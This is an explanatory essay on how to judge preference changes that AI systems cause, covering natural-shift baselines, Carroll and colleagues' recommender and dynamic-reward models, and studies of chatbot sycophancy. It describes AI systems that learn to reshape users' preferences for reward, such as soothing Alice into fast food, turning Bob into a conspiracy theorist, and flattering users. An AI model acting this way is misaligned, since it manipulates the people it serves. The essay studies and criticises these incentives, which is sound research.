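# Judging AI-Induced Preference Change: Natural-Shift Baselines and Objective-Good Standards

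## Why satisfied preferences cannot show that a change in them was good

AI-induced preference change happens when using an AI system changes what a person likes, wants or values. The system may be a recommender (software that picks which video, song or post to show next) or a chatbot that people turn to for advice and company. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions a casual listener turned into an obsessed fan by a weekend of YouTube recommendations, and people who come to rely on an AI therapist or an AI romantic partner as a main source of support. Some of these changes are surely fine and others look like damage, but it is hard to say which are which, and on what grounds.

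A common way to judge whether a product or policy has done people good is to check whether they got what they wanted. Much of welfare economics does this, with good reason, because economists can measure choices or willingness to pay without taking a view about the good life. But *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that this method becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. A restaurant can please its diners by cooking better or by lowering their standards, and the number of pleased diners may be the same either way.

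### How a system can succeed by changing its users

A preference is a person's disposition to rank or value options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, of the form "A prefers X to Y", which distinguishes it from beliefs about matters of fact. A preference also differs from a single choice, since someone may order a burger because nothing else is open, or because she wrongly believes it is low in salt, without valuing burgers over salad. But beliefs and choices can both change preferences. New beliefs often bring new preferences, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people often do something first and come to like it later. A company that only wants more clicks can therefore change its users' preferences as a by-product.

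Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example of this problem. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant learns to soothe her. Alice settles into a guilt-free routine of fast food, and she really is satisfied.

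Some invented numbers show why this happens. Suppose that encouragement earns a satisfaction score of 6 every month. Soothing earns only 3 in the first month, while Alice still worries, and 9 in every month after that, once the worry has gone. Over a year encouragement brings in 12 × 6 = 72 points and soothing brings in 3 + 11 × 9 = 102. A training process that ranks these two strategies by their yearly total will favour soothing. Nobody wrote "make Alice stop caring about her health" into the objective. Her preferences are one more part of the environment that the assistant's actions can alter, and altering them pays. An objective has an influence incentive when every best way of meeting it involves changing the person's preferences, as it does here. (Carroll and colleagues also build a formal model of such cases, in which the user's way of scoring outcomes can change as the system acts.)

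Commercial developers have faced a version of this pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the model had become too sycophantic, agreeing with people and flattering them too much. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence that ratings can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show whether the flattery changed anyone.

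Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and they ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one experiment, described in the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to side with the user or not to. People who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

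These are judgments and intentions recorded right after one conversation, so they don't show whether any lasting preference changed. The result still counts against the satisfaction test, because a developer who looked only at the ratings would have kept the version that made people less willing to reconcile. Even calling this a change for the worse assumes that people are better off mending their quarrels than feeling vindicated, which the ratings cannot establish.

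### Two Alices and a circle

At the end, Alice sincerely approves of what the assistant did. But if someone had described the outcome to her at the beginning, she might well have been horrified and called it manipulation, just as sincerely.

The later Alice's judgment carries some weight, because she is the one living the life in question and people often judge better in hindsight. But the process being evaluated produced her approval. Taking that approval as proof that the process was good is circular, because it assumes that the process produces sound approvals. Judging by her approval would also favour an assistant that removed her concern completely over one that soothed her only halfway and left her with some complaints.

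Judging the change by the earlier Alice's preferences avoids that fault, but it assumes that the preferences she happened to have when she switched the assistant on were the right ones, which nobody has shown either. Those preferences also had causes, including advertisements, relatives and the apps she used before. The rule would also block changes that nearly everyone would welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, a man who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his starting preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. This is lock-in, in which the system holds a person's preferences at an earlier state and so blocks later, legitimate change.

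Asking Alice again every few months does not help, because once her preferences have changed, she will answer according to the new ones and may ask for more of the same.

The deadlock is hard to break because the pattern of approval and disapproval doesn't show which side is right. Suppose that Alice's fear of unhealthy food came from an eating disorder, and that the assistant soothed it until she could eat a burger with friends without panicking. The earlier Alice might still be horrified and the later Alice still content, yet most people would now side with the later one. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their example of an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. They note that the influence can even seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story. To decide between the two Alices, we have to look beyond their verdicts, to how the change came about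 or what it did to her life.

Philosophers who want to keep preferences as the standard would consult an idealised Alice, one who has deliberated calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. This helps in crude cases, since Alice might withdraw her approval if she had seen her own blood results. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there seems to be no easy way to work out what a person's idealised preferences would be. Franklin and colleagues add that the idealising conditions are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that the more emotional parts of their lives show what they truly want, and they would not accept the preferences of a calm version of themselves as their own. So somebody has to choose the conditions, and if Alice does, the assistant may have changed her mind about those too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan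 and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every method of correcting preferences, such as adjusting for bias or excluding choices made while addicted, depends on a judgement about what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and a ranking of options does not contain that judgement.

Another option is to favor the deeper preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice's wish to be someone who looks after herself is plausibly deeper than her craving for fries, which is a reason to give it more weight. But Kanwal and Tran also hold that preferences of all these kinds change over time, and an assistant that talks to Alice every day has the chance to influence the deep ones too.

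A person's approval can still be some evidence that a change in their preferences was good. If Alice learned exactly how the assistant had influenced her, considered the alternatives, and still approved, the strength of that evidence would depend on whether the assistant had also affected how she reflects.

### Influence, manipulation and harm

People arguing about cases like Alice's can easily confuse three questions: whether the AI influenced her, whether it manipulated her, and whether the change was bad for her.

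An AI has influenced a person's preferences if they developed differently from how they would have without it. Calling this influence is not a criticism. Teachers and therapists influence people all the time, and Carroll and colleagues say that influence may be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots have to offer.

Manipulation concerns how a person is influenced. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Many philosophers also treat covertness as central, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips are obvious and still seem manipulative. Rival accounts therefore treat manipulation as a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure. Flattery by chatbots is hard for the covert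 account to explain. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the sycophancy study, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them, yet the participants' judgments still shifted.

It is also unclear when a machine intends an effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that a system does so if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, but they concede that researchers have not agreed on what this means in practice. Whether Alice's assistant manipulated her therefore depends on which account of manipulation is correct and on details the example leaves out, such as whether it misled her about the risks.

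Whether Alice was harmed depends on whether she ended up worse off, and answering either of the other questions does not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. The tactic may be objectionable, but it plausibly leaves her better off. Conversely, an assistant could argue openly and honestly for a diet, persuade Alice, and make her ill because the argument was mistaken.

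The word "legitimate" often blurs the difference between how a preference changed and whether the change was harmful. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that deciding which changes in a person's moral preferences an AI should follow requires understanding the mechanism behind them, because a shift towards well-formed preferences deserves a response that random fluctuation does not. That is sensible advice for a designer, but a person can reason carefully and still form preferences that make her life worse.

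### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers and economists argued about a similar problem long before recommender systems existed. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a 1983 book, calls such preferences adaptive because they adjust to what is possible. He asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice if the wants may come from a process that pre-empts the choice. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he will not get them. In a passage that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the economist Amartya Sen observes that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on happiness after learning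 to "take pleasure in small mercies". Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), discusses people who have learned not to want basic opportunities because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. In all these cases, satisfaction is weak evidence of a good life.

Adaptation alone does not prove that anything went wrong, however. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has not deceived herself. The paper separates good adaptations from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference, which is a natural test for the runner. For Alice the test is circular, because her appraisal is among the things the assistant changed. Her case also differs from the fox's. The fox adapted because the vine hung too high,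 and no one was trying to please it, whereas a developer who optimises for satisfaction is running a search that will find an easy way to raise it by changing the user, if there is one.

### Two standards

The natural-shift standard compares a change in someone's preferences with how those preferences would have developed without the AI. For Alice, the judgment depends on whether she would have drifted back to fast food on her own. The objective-good standard is based on whether the change leaves the person better or worse off in goods and capabilities (real opportunities to do or be something valuable) that matter whatever the person wants. Applying it to Alice means checking her health and whether she can still change her mind.

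A useful standard must tell us whether a change in preferences is good or bad. Finding that Alice's preferences now differ from what they would have been doesn't settle whether the difference is bad. The standard must also stay fixed while the AI acts. If we judge by the opinions of current users, or by the habits of a population that has lived with the same assistant for years, the AI can change the standard along with the person, and the judgment becomes circular again.

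Timing also makes it hard to apply. A developer choosing a training objective needs an answer before release, when it is too early to ask Alice how she views the change. An auditor working a year after release can interview her and read her medical records, but cannot observe how she would have been without the assistant.

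## How recommender research defines and measures natural preference shift

To apply the natural-shift standard before release, a developer has to predict how people's preferences would develop with and without the new system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict both from records of what users saw and what they picked. The idea had appeared in a short conference abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), under the name "safe policy". The 2022 paper added a definition of natural preference shift as the way a person's preferences would change if a recommender chose items at random. It also added a formula for how far a real recommender departs from that course, and a test on simulated users.

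### Reading preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time t as a vector (a list of numbers), uₜ, and each item as another vector, xₜ. If the numbers stand for comedy and news, a viewer with preferences (0.9, 0.1) likes comedy a lot and news a little. A comedy clip is (1, 0) and a news bulletin is (0, 1). Her engagement, which here means the value she gets from an item, is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The comedy clip gives her 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the bulletin gives her 0.1.

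At each step the recommender shows her a slate (a list of items) and she picks one. The company can record the slate and the pick, but it never observes her preferences. To infer them, it needs a choice model, a rule that links what people prefer to what they pick. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, in which the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^(β × engagement). β sets how closely people's picks follow their preferences. If the slate is half comedy and half news, our viewer picks comedy 69% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 4.

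Her average engagement also rises, from 0.65 to 0.87, because she picks fewer items she doesn't care for. So if people with certain preferences choose more predictably than others, a recommender can raise engagement by moving everyone towards those preferences.

The choice model is a major assumption. If the viewer suddenly picks the news, her taste may have changed, or she may pick at random more often than the company thought. Carroll and colleagues argue that without some such assumption, nobody could infer preferences from picks at all. Even with it, different guesses about her preferences can predict exactly the same picks. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) object to this kind of inference across the field, arguing that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. In the 2022 model, a "preference" is whatever explains the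 next pick, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this doesn't capture long-term preferences well. For example, Alice's wish to be someone who looks after herself might not appear in her vector at all.

### Forecasting the effect of a recommender before release

In most earlier simulation studies, researchers specified by hand how users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to learn this from past data. The network takes a user's previous slates and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice model converts that distribution into a probability for each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the items users picked, so the training data doesn't need to include users' preferences.

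Forecasting under a new recommender then works like this:

1. The network estimates the user's current preferences from her history.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate for her.
3. The program draws a pick at random, using the probabilities from the choice model.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to her history, as though they had really happened, and starts again from step 1.

Each run produces one possible future. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of where her preferences will go.

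Earlier recommenders may already have changed the preferences of people who use the platform. If the current system has pushed someone to an extreme, a forecast that starts from today will treat that extreme as her starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's preferences when she joined, based on her later behaviour, and a further one to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. An auditor would need this kind of estimate to know how an existing user's preferences would have developed without the system, but it was the least accurate of the predictions Carroll and colleagues made.

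### Safe shifts and the random recommender

Carroll and colleagues pick out a few courses of preference change that they trust not to be especially harmful, call these "safe shifts", and flag any recommender whose effects depart from them. They don't try to define which changes are good. Research on AI side effects takes a similar approach. Designers penalise a system for disturbing things that its objective leaves out, and they have to choose a baseline from which to measure the disturbance.

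Because no list of safe shifts will be complete, the method will sometimes flag a harmless recommender, so a flag is only a reason to investigate further.

One way to define a safe shift is to treat a person's initial preferences as the baseline and any departure from them as suspect. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude", because people's preferences change all the time without a recommender's influence. A system that only minimised such departures would be optimised to keep users' preferences as they were, an outcome known as lock-in.

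Their other candidate is the natural preference shift. They start from an ideal, asking how a person's preferences would evolve if she were "omniscient" and had full agency over the process. She would have direct access to all content and be able to take it in, rather than being limited to a small, biased slate.

Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues instead consider users who are shown random recommendations. These reflect the whole catalogue, so they can't steer anyone or give a false impression of what is available. But such a user is still far from the ideal, because she sees only a sample of the catalogue and has no more control than before over how her tastes develop. Even a perfect forecast of her preferences under random recommendations would only approximate what Carroll and colleagues originally wanted to know.

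It may also poorly approximate having no recommender, since people often follow even random recommendations closely, according to research that *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites. Choosing full access as the ideal is also arguably a value judgment.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. Suppose a recipe app got him to like them. His preferences would then differ from those he would have formed by browsing recipes at random, so the natural-shift measure could penalize the app for a change he wanted. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender has to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. It could also ask for consent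 before showing something likely to change people's preferences, much as film classification warns viewers before a film starts.

This objection counts against using the random recommender as the only test, but it doesn't defeat the framework, because a designer could add user-requested changes to the list of safe shifts. However, Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also change meta-preferences.

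### A distance that can be negative

To measure how far a recommender's effects are from a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues use this formula:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(induced) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

Here xₜ is the item the person picks while using the recommender under test, uₜ(induced) is her preferences at that time, and uₜ(safe) is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. E is the average over possible outcomes, and Σₜ is the sum over all time steps. The formula takes her expected engagement with the items she picks, subtracts the engagement the same items would have given her under the safe preferences, and adds up the differences.

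Suppose the recommender has left our viewer with preferences (0.9, 0.1), and random slates would have left her with (0.5, 0.5). If she picks the comedy clip (1, 0), the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If she picks the news bulletin (0, 1), the difference is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If she picks each once, the differences add up to zero, even though her preferences were equally far from their natural course both times.

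D measures whether the items a recommender gets someone to pick would also have suited the person she would otherwise have become. It can be negative, so it isn't really a distance. This is a sensible thing to check, but the result can differ greatly from how far her preferences have moved.

D depends on the slate. When the slate is half comedy and half news and β = 1, the expected difference at each step is 0.15. If the recommender fills 90% of the slate with news, the difference becomes −0.24, even though neither set of preferences has changed.

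D can also miss interests that a person has lost. Say the viewer would naturally have stayed interested in music, but the recommender extinguished that interest. She no longer picks music, so the items she does pick have a zero in the music position, and the lost interest adds nothing to the total. This is a serious gap in a measure of preference change, because people usually stop choosing things they have lost interest in.

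Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs, and later researchers have proposed some. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) show each simulated user every item individually before any recommendations and rank her favourites. After some rounds of recommendations, they rank her favourites again and compare the two lists, giving the most weight to the top items. The score runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no items in common, so one change can't cancel out another. It would also detect the lost interest in music if music had been among her favourites. But the baseline is her initial preferences, so the score includes changes that would have happened without the recommender.

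Zhu and colleagues separately measure how far people's choices drift from their initial favourites, which can happen even when their preferences don't change. In one of their simulations, travellers choose between a slow, cheap option, a fast, expensive one that they like best, and a decoy that is slightly slower and slightly more expensive than the slow option. Putting the slow option and the decoy at the top of the list raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% but cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%.

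Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences themselves. For our viewer, the straight-line distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.57, whatever she picks. They cap both the total of these distances over the whole period and the distance at any single step, which limits both slow drift and sudden jumps. They leave the choice of baseline to the designer, who might use minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

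Kanwal and Tran's formula compares average preferences, though, so opposite shifts can again cancel out. Suppose an AI is equally likely to push a neutral person to (0.9, 0.1) or to (0.1, 0.9). Her average future preferences are still (0.5, 0.5), so the measured distance from a neutral baseline is zero. A designer could fix this by calculating the distance for each possible future and then averaging the distances. Kanwal and Tran present their version as a starting point and have not tested it on real or simulated users.

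### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues tested their forecasts on simulated users because they could look up those users' true preferences. Preferences and items are represented as directions on a circle. Engagement is highest when an item points the same way as the user's preferences and lowest when it points the opposite way. Users start out near 130 degrees. They choose most predictably around 80 degrees (where β is 1) and 270 degrees (where β is 4), and these two points act as attractors. With random slates, preferences drift mostly towards 80 degrees, but a recommender can get more engagement by shifting them to 270 degrees.

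The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to prefer. Each simulated user expects the next slate to resemble the most common items on the current one, and leans towards preferences that would make such a slate more enjoyable, though she still gives nine-tenths of the weight to the preferences she already has. The same rule applies when the slates are random, so even the "natural" shift in this test comes partly from users learning to like what they expect to be shown.

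The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories, each 10 steps long, and used 7,500 to train their networks and the other 2,500 to check the networks. They then compared a myopic recommender, which maximises engagement at the next step, with one that uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole sequence.

They trained each kind with and without a penalty for departing from both safe shifts. Call the engagement from the picked items A under the user's actual preferences, I under her initial preferences, and N under her natural ones. The two distances are then A − I and A − N. Subtracting a third of each from A gives

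A − (A − I)/3 − (A − N)/3 = (A + I + N)/3.

So with these weights, penalising the shifts amounts to looking for items that would suit the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have become. The researchers score every recommender by the sum A + I + N. These are the results when they had full access to the simulated users' true preferences:

| Recommender | Actual preferences (A) | Initial preferences (I) | Natural preferences (N) | Sum |
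|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, 7.49, and the lowest sum, 6.33, by driving nearly everyone to the same region of the circle. The items users picked would have been worth −1.09 under the preferences they would have developed naturally, so the distance from the natural shift is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58. With the penalty, that distance drops to 5.28 − 4.57 = 0.71 and the sum rises to 16.05.

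Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

The higher sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise it. The increase mainly shows that the training worked. The researchers did not separately measure whether the simulated users were better off. They judged the unpenalised shifts undesirable by looking at plots of where preferences ended up and asking how we would feel if the circle stood for political views.

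The bottom row also shows a negative distance from initial preferences for the penalised reinforcement-learning recommender (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93), which means that the items it picked suited users' old preferences better than their current ones. A true distance would be smallest at zero, when the preferences match, but this formula gives extra credit for going below zero. It can therefore reward a system for favouring users' old preferences over their current ones, which is odd for a method meant to avoid lock-in.

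In practice a company would have only the network's estimates. For the unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender, the estimated distance from the natural shift was 3.53, but the true distance was 8.58. The penalised version still scored well ahead on the estimates, by 14.87 to 8.91, so a company relying on them would have chosen correctly between the two. But a regulator who used them to enforce a fixed limit on the distance of, say, 5 would have approved the unpenalised recommender, even though its true distance was far over the limit.

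The network also had unusually helpful data. In half of the trajectories, the recommender showed exactly the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. A commercial platform probably has few records of users responding to random slates, and without them the natural shift would be harder to forecast.

### Beyond simulated users

The test shows that the method can work in a simulation whose rules the researchers wrote. It can't show that real preferences follow those rules. Nor can it show that any real recommender manipulates people, because Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their simulated users have to pick something from every slate and hold beliefs only about what the next slate will contain. Real people's preferences depend on many other beliefs. For example, a viewer might lose interest in the news because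 she has decided that journalists lie, and the simulation doesn't include that kind of change.

Some recent work tests the assumptions behind such simulations against real behaviour. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared simulated film choices with what users watched of their own accord, and found that a single choice model for everybody has clear limits. They recommend models that differ from user to user. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), a study of children's music listening, they question whether researchers can rely on behavioural assumptions to model users at all. These findings matter for the natural-shift measure because it uses one choice model to infer everyone's preferences. When Carroll and colleagues gave their network a somewhat wrong choice model, its predictions held up, but they got worse as the error grew.

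*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that many recommender simulations also leave out periodic retraining. Real platforms retrain their models often, so the recommender and its users keep changing together.

Researchers can also simulate people with language models. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 simulated users scroll through a catalogue that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher than before, which matches the exposure effect known from psychology. This is encouraging, but the language model may have learned the effect from descriptions in its training data, and the researchers say the method needs more validation.

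Data from real platforms comes from real people rather than simulated ones, but it lacks a baseline for comparison. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon book ratings to study "barrier-to-exit", a measure of how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. The study doesn't estimate what readers would have come to like without Amazon's recommendations. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) notes that a credible picture of the world without recommender systems is hard to find.

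Experiments on chatbots have begun to provide comparisons with real people, though none uses the 2022 formula. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 US adults who reasoned about a decision. Those who talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini moved towards more personal priorities than people in a control group with a non-interactive AI. The shift had receded by the next task. A measure that adds up differences over months would barely register such a brief shift, but the shift could still matter if the person made her decision while it lasted.

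In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants used an AI every day for four weeks. At the start and end, they reported whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. The share who preferred a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% among people assigned to personal conversations, but only from 83.1% to 81.6% among those assigned to non-personal topics.

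The personal group's shift is 10.3 percentage points when the baseline is its initial preferences and 8.8 points when the baseline is the non-personal group. But the non-personal group also talked to an AI every day, so the AI may have caused part of that group's 1.5-point change, and the study can't show how their preferences would have developed without it.

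## Training an AI by the preferences people would have had without it

A developer who can forecast how people's preferences would develop without an AI can also train the AI to satisfy those preferences. The 2022 recommender test did this in part with its penalised systems. A flawed baseline matters more in training than in measurement. An auditor who uses one will misjudge some systems, but training selects for whatever behaviour scores best, which may be behaviour that scores well only because of the flaw.

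In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend the idea from recommenders to any AI that can change the people it serves. They compare eight training objectives, including one based on natural preferences, and conclude that each either risks rewarding influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Their evidence is a handful of invented cases, small enough to solve exactly. Such cases can prove that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail with real users.

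### A decision process in which the person can change

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives what happened a numerical score. The AI's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so nobody has to ask whose scores to use.

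Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T, a rule giving the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function for each cognitive state θ.

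The AI's action can therefore change how the person scores everything afterwards. A person in one cognitive state can also score events that happen while she is in another. For example, on the day Alice asks for help with her diet, she can score a future year of eating burgers without guilt. If no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which scores count.

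A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from human feedback can't reliably separate them. Influence, as the paper defines it, therefore covers more than induced preference shifts. A chatbot that corrects a patient's false belief about a drug may change how she scores its advice, even though she still wants the same thing, to get well.

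The baseline is the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step, though "nothing" is hard to specify for a real product. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution this policy produces over the person's whole sequence of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …). An AI influences the person if its policy produces a different distribution. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

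This definition does not depend on intention. Suppose a developer rewards an AI only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change people's tastes. The objective then has an influence incentive, even though the AI was not rewarded for changing them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob is not naturally a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives −100 to each step with conspiracy content and +10 to each step without it. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives +100 to each step with the content and −100 to each step without it.

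Write rₜ(θ) for the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. Recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement in effect use the real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

E[ Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) ]

Over two steps, showing conspiracy content earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

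Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that nobody can undo. If the AI can get a higher average score after changing the person than it ever could without changing her, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her. Short horizons don't solve the problem, because clickbait raises the AI's score in a single step.

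The initial reward instead scores every step by the preferences the person started with:

E[ Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) ]

If Bob starts in his natural state, three steps of conspiracy content score −300, so the AI leaves him alone. The same content scores +300 if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he then returned to his natural state by chance, the AI would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. This lock-in occurs because the AI's actions are still scored by his starting preferences.

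The natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid this. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step under inaction, weighted by their probability:

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · rₜ(θ) ]

Without the AI's influence, Bob would have stayed as he was, so each step of conspiracy content scores -100. The AI could still convert him, but the +100s from his new enthusiasm wouldn't count. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would have recovered after one step of inaction. The AI therefore has a reason to show him conspiracy content only at the first step, and after that it does best to let him recover.

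That last result depends on keeping the baseline fixed at the point when Bob starts using the system. Suppose the AI instead makes a new plan at every step, starting from Bob's preferences at that step. If he is a conspiracy theorist by then, those preferences count for one more step, so the AI shows him another theory and leaves his recovery for later. At the next step it does the same. Carroll and colleagues solved for the behaviour of an AI that replans in this way and confirmed that it influences him for ever.

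Keeping the original baseline also has a drawback, because the formula averages over the ways a person's preferences might have developed and doesn't account for how they did develop. Suppose a forecast made in January gives a woman an 80% chance of still eating meat in June. A meat-eater would score a steak recipe at 10 and a lentil recipe at 0, and a vegetarian would score them at −10 and 5. The expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 for the steak and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the lentils. If she became a vegetarian in March, after a talk with her sister, the AI will still send her steak recipes in June. Replanning from her current preferences would fix this, but it also keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist. To get both cases right, the system would have to distinguish the changes it caused from those it didn't.

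### Derek, who would hate being a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Without his AI assistant's influence, he never pursues this ambition. The assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but once he was one, he would be averse to that life.

The unhappy Derek gives −10 to each step of life as a poet. Suppose the ambitious Derek gives each step +10 (an invented figure) and both give 0 to a life without poetry. Ten steps as a poet are then worth +100 by Derek's original preferences and −100 by the preferences he has while living that life.

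An AI trained on either the initial reward or the natural-shifts reward encourages Derek. Without the AI, he would have remained an ambitious man who doesn't write, so the natural-shifts reward evaluates every step by that man's preferences. Those preferences favour encouragement, so the AI pushes him off the course he would have followed without it, and it keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate the writer's life. The natural-shifts reward determines which preferences are used for scoring, but it doesn't stop Derek's real preferences from moving away from them.

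Carroll and colleagues count this as a bad outcome, though they say such labels are judgment calls. This one is open to dispute because Derek wanted to be a poet even if it meant giving up his happiness, and someone who values achievement above contentment could reasonably agree with him.

The natural-shifts reward is harder to defend in the paper's clickbait example. A reader enjoys clickbait at first, but it destroys her trust in the site, and she then scores everything there lower. If the site had shown her ordinary news, which the paper treats as inaction, she would have kept her trust. The natural-shifts reward scores every item by the preferences of a reader who still trusts the site, so clickbait always scores highest. An AI trained on this reward keeps showing her clickbait indefinitely, even though she no longer enjoys it. An AI trained on the real-time reward over several steps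 would show her news until the final step. So the natural baseline does worse here than the engagement objective it was supposed to improve on.

### Forbidding influence, or giving every self a veto

A more direct remedy is to forbid the AI to influence the person at all. The constrained real-time reward maximises

E[ Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) ]

but only among policies for which

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

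This protects both men, since the AI may neither convert Bob nor push Derek into poetry. But the two distributions must match exactly over the whole sequence, so the AI may not take any action that changes how someone scores things, even if the change is welcome. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy left.

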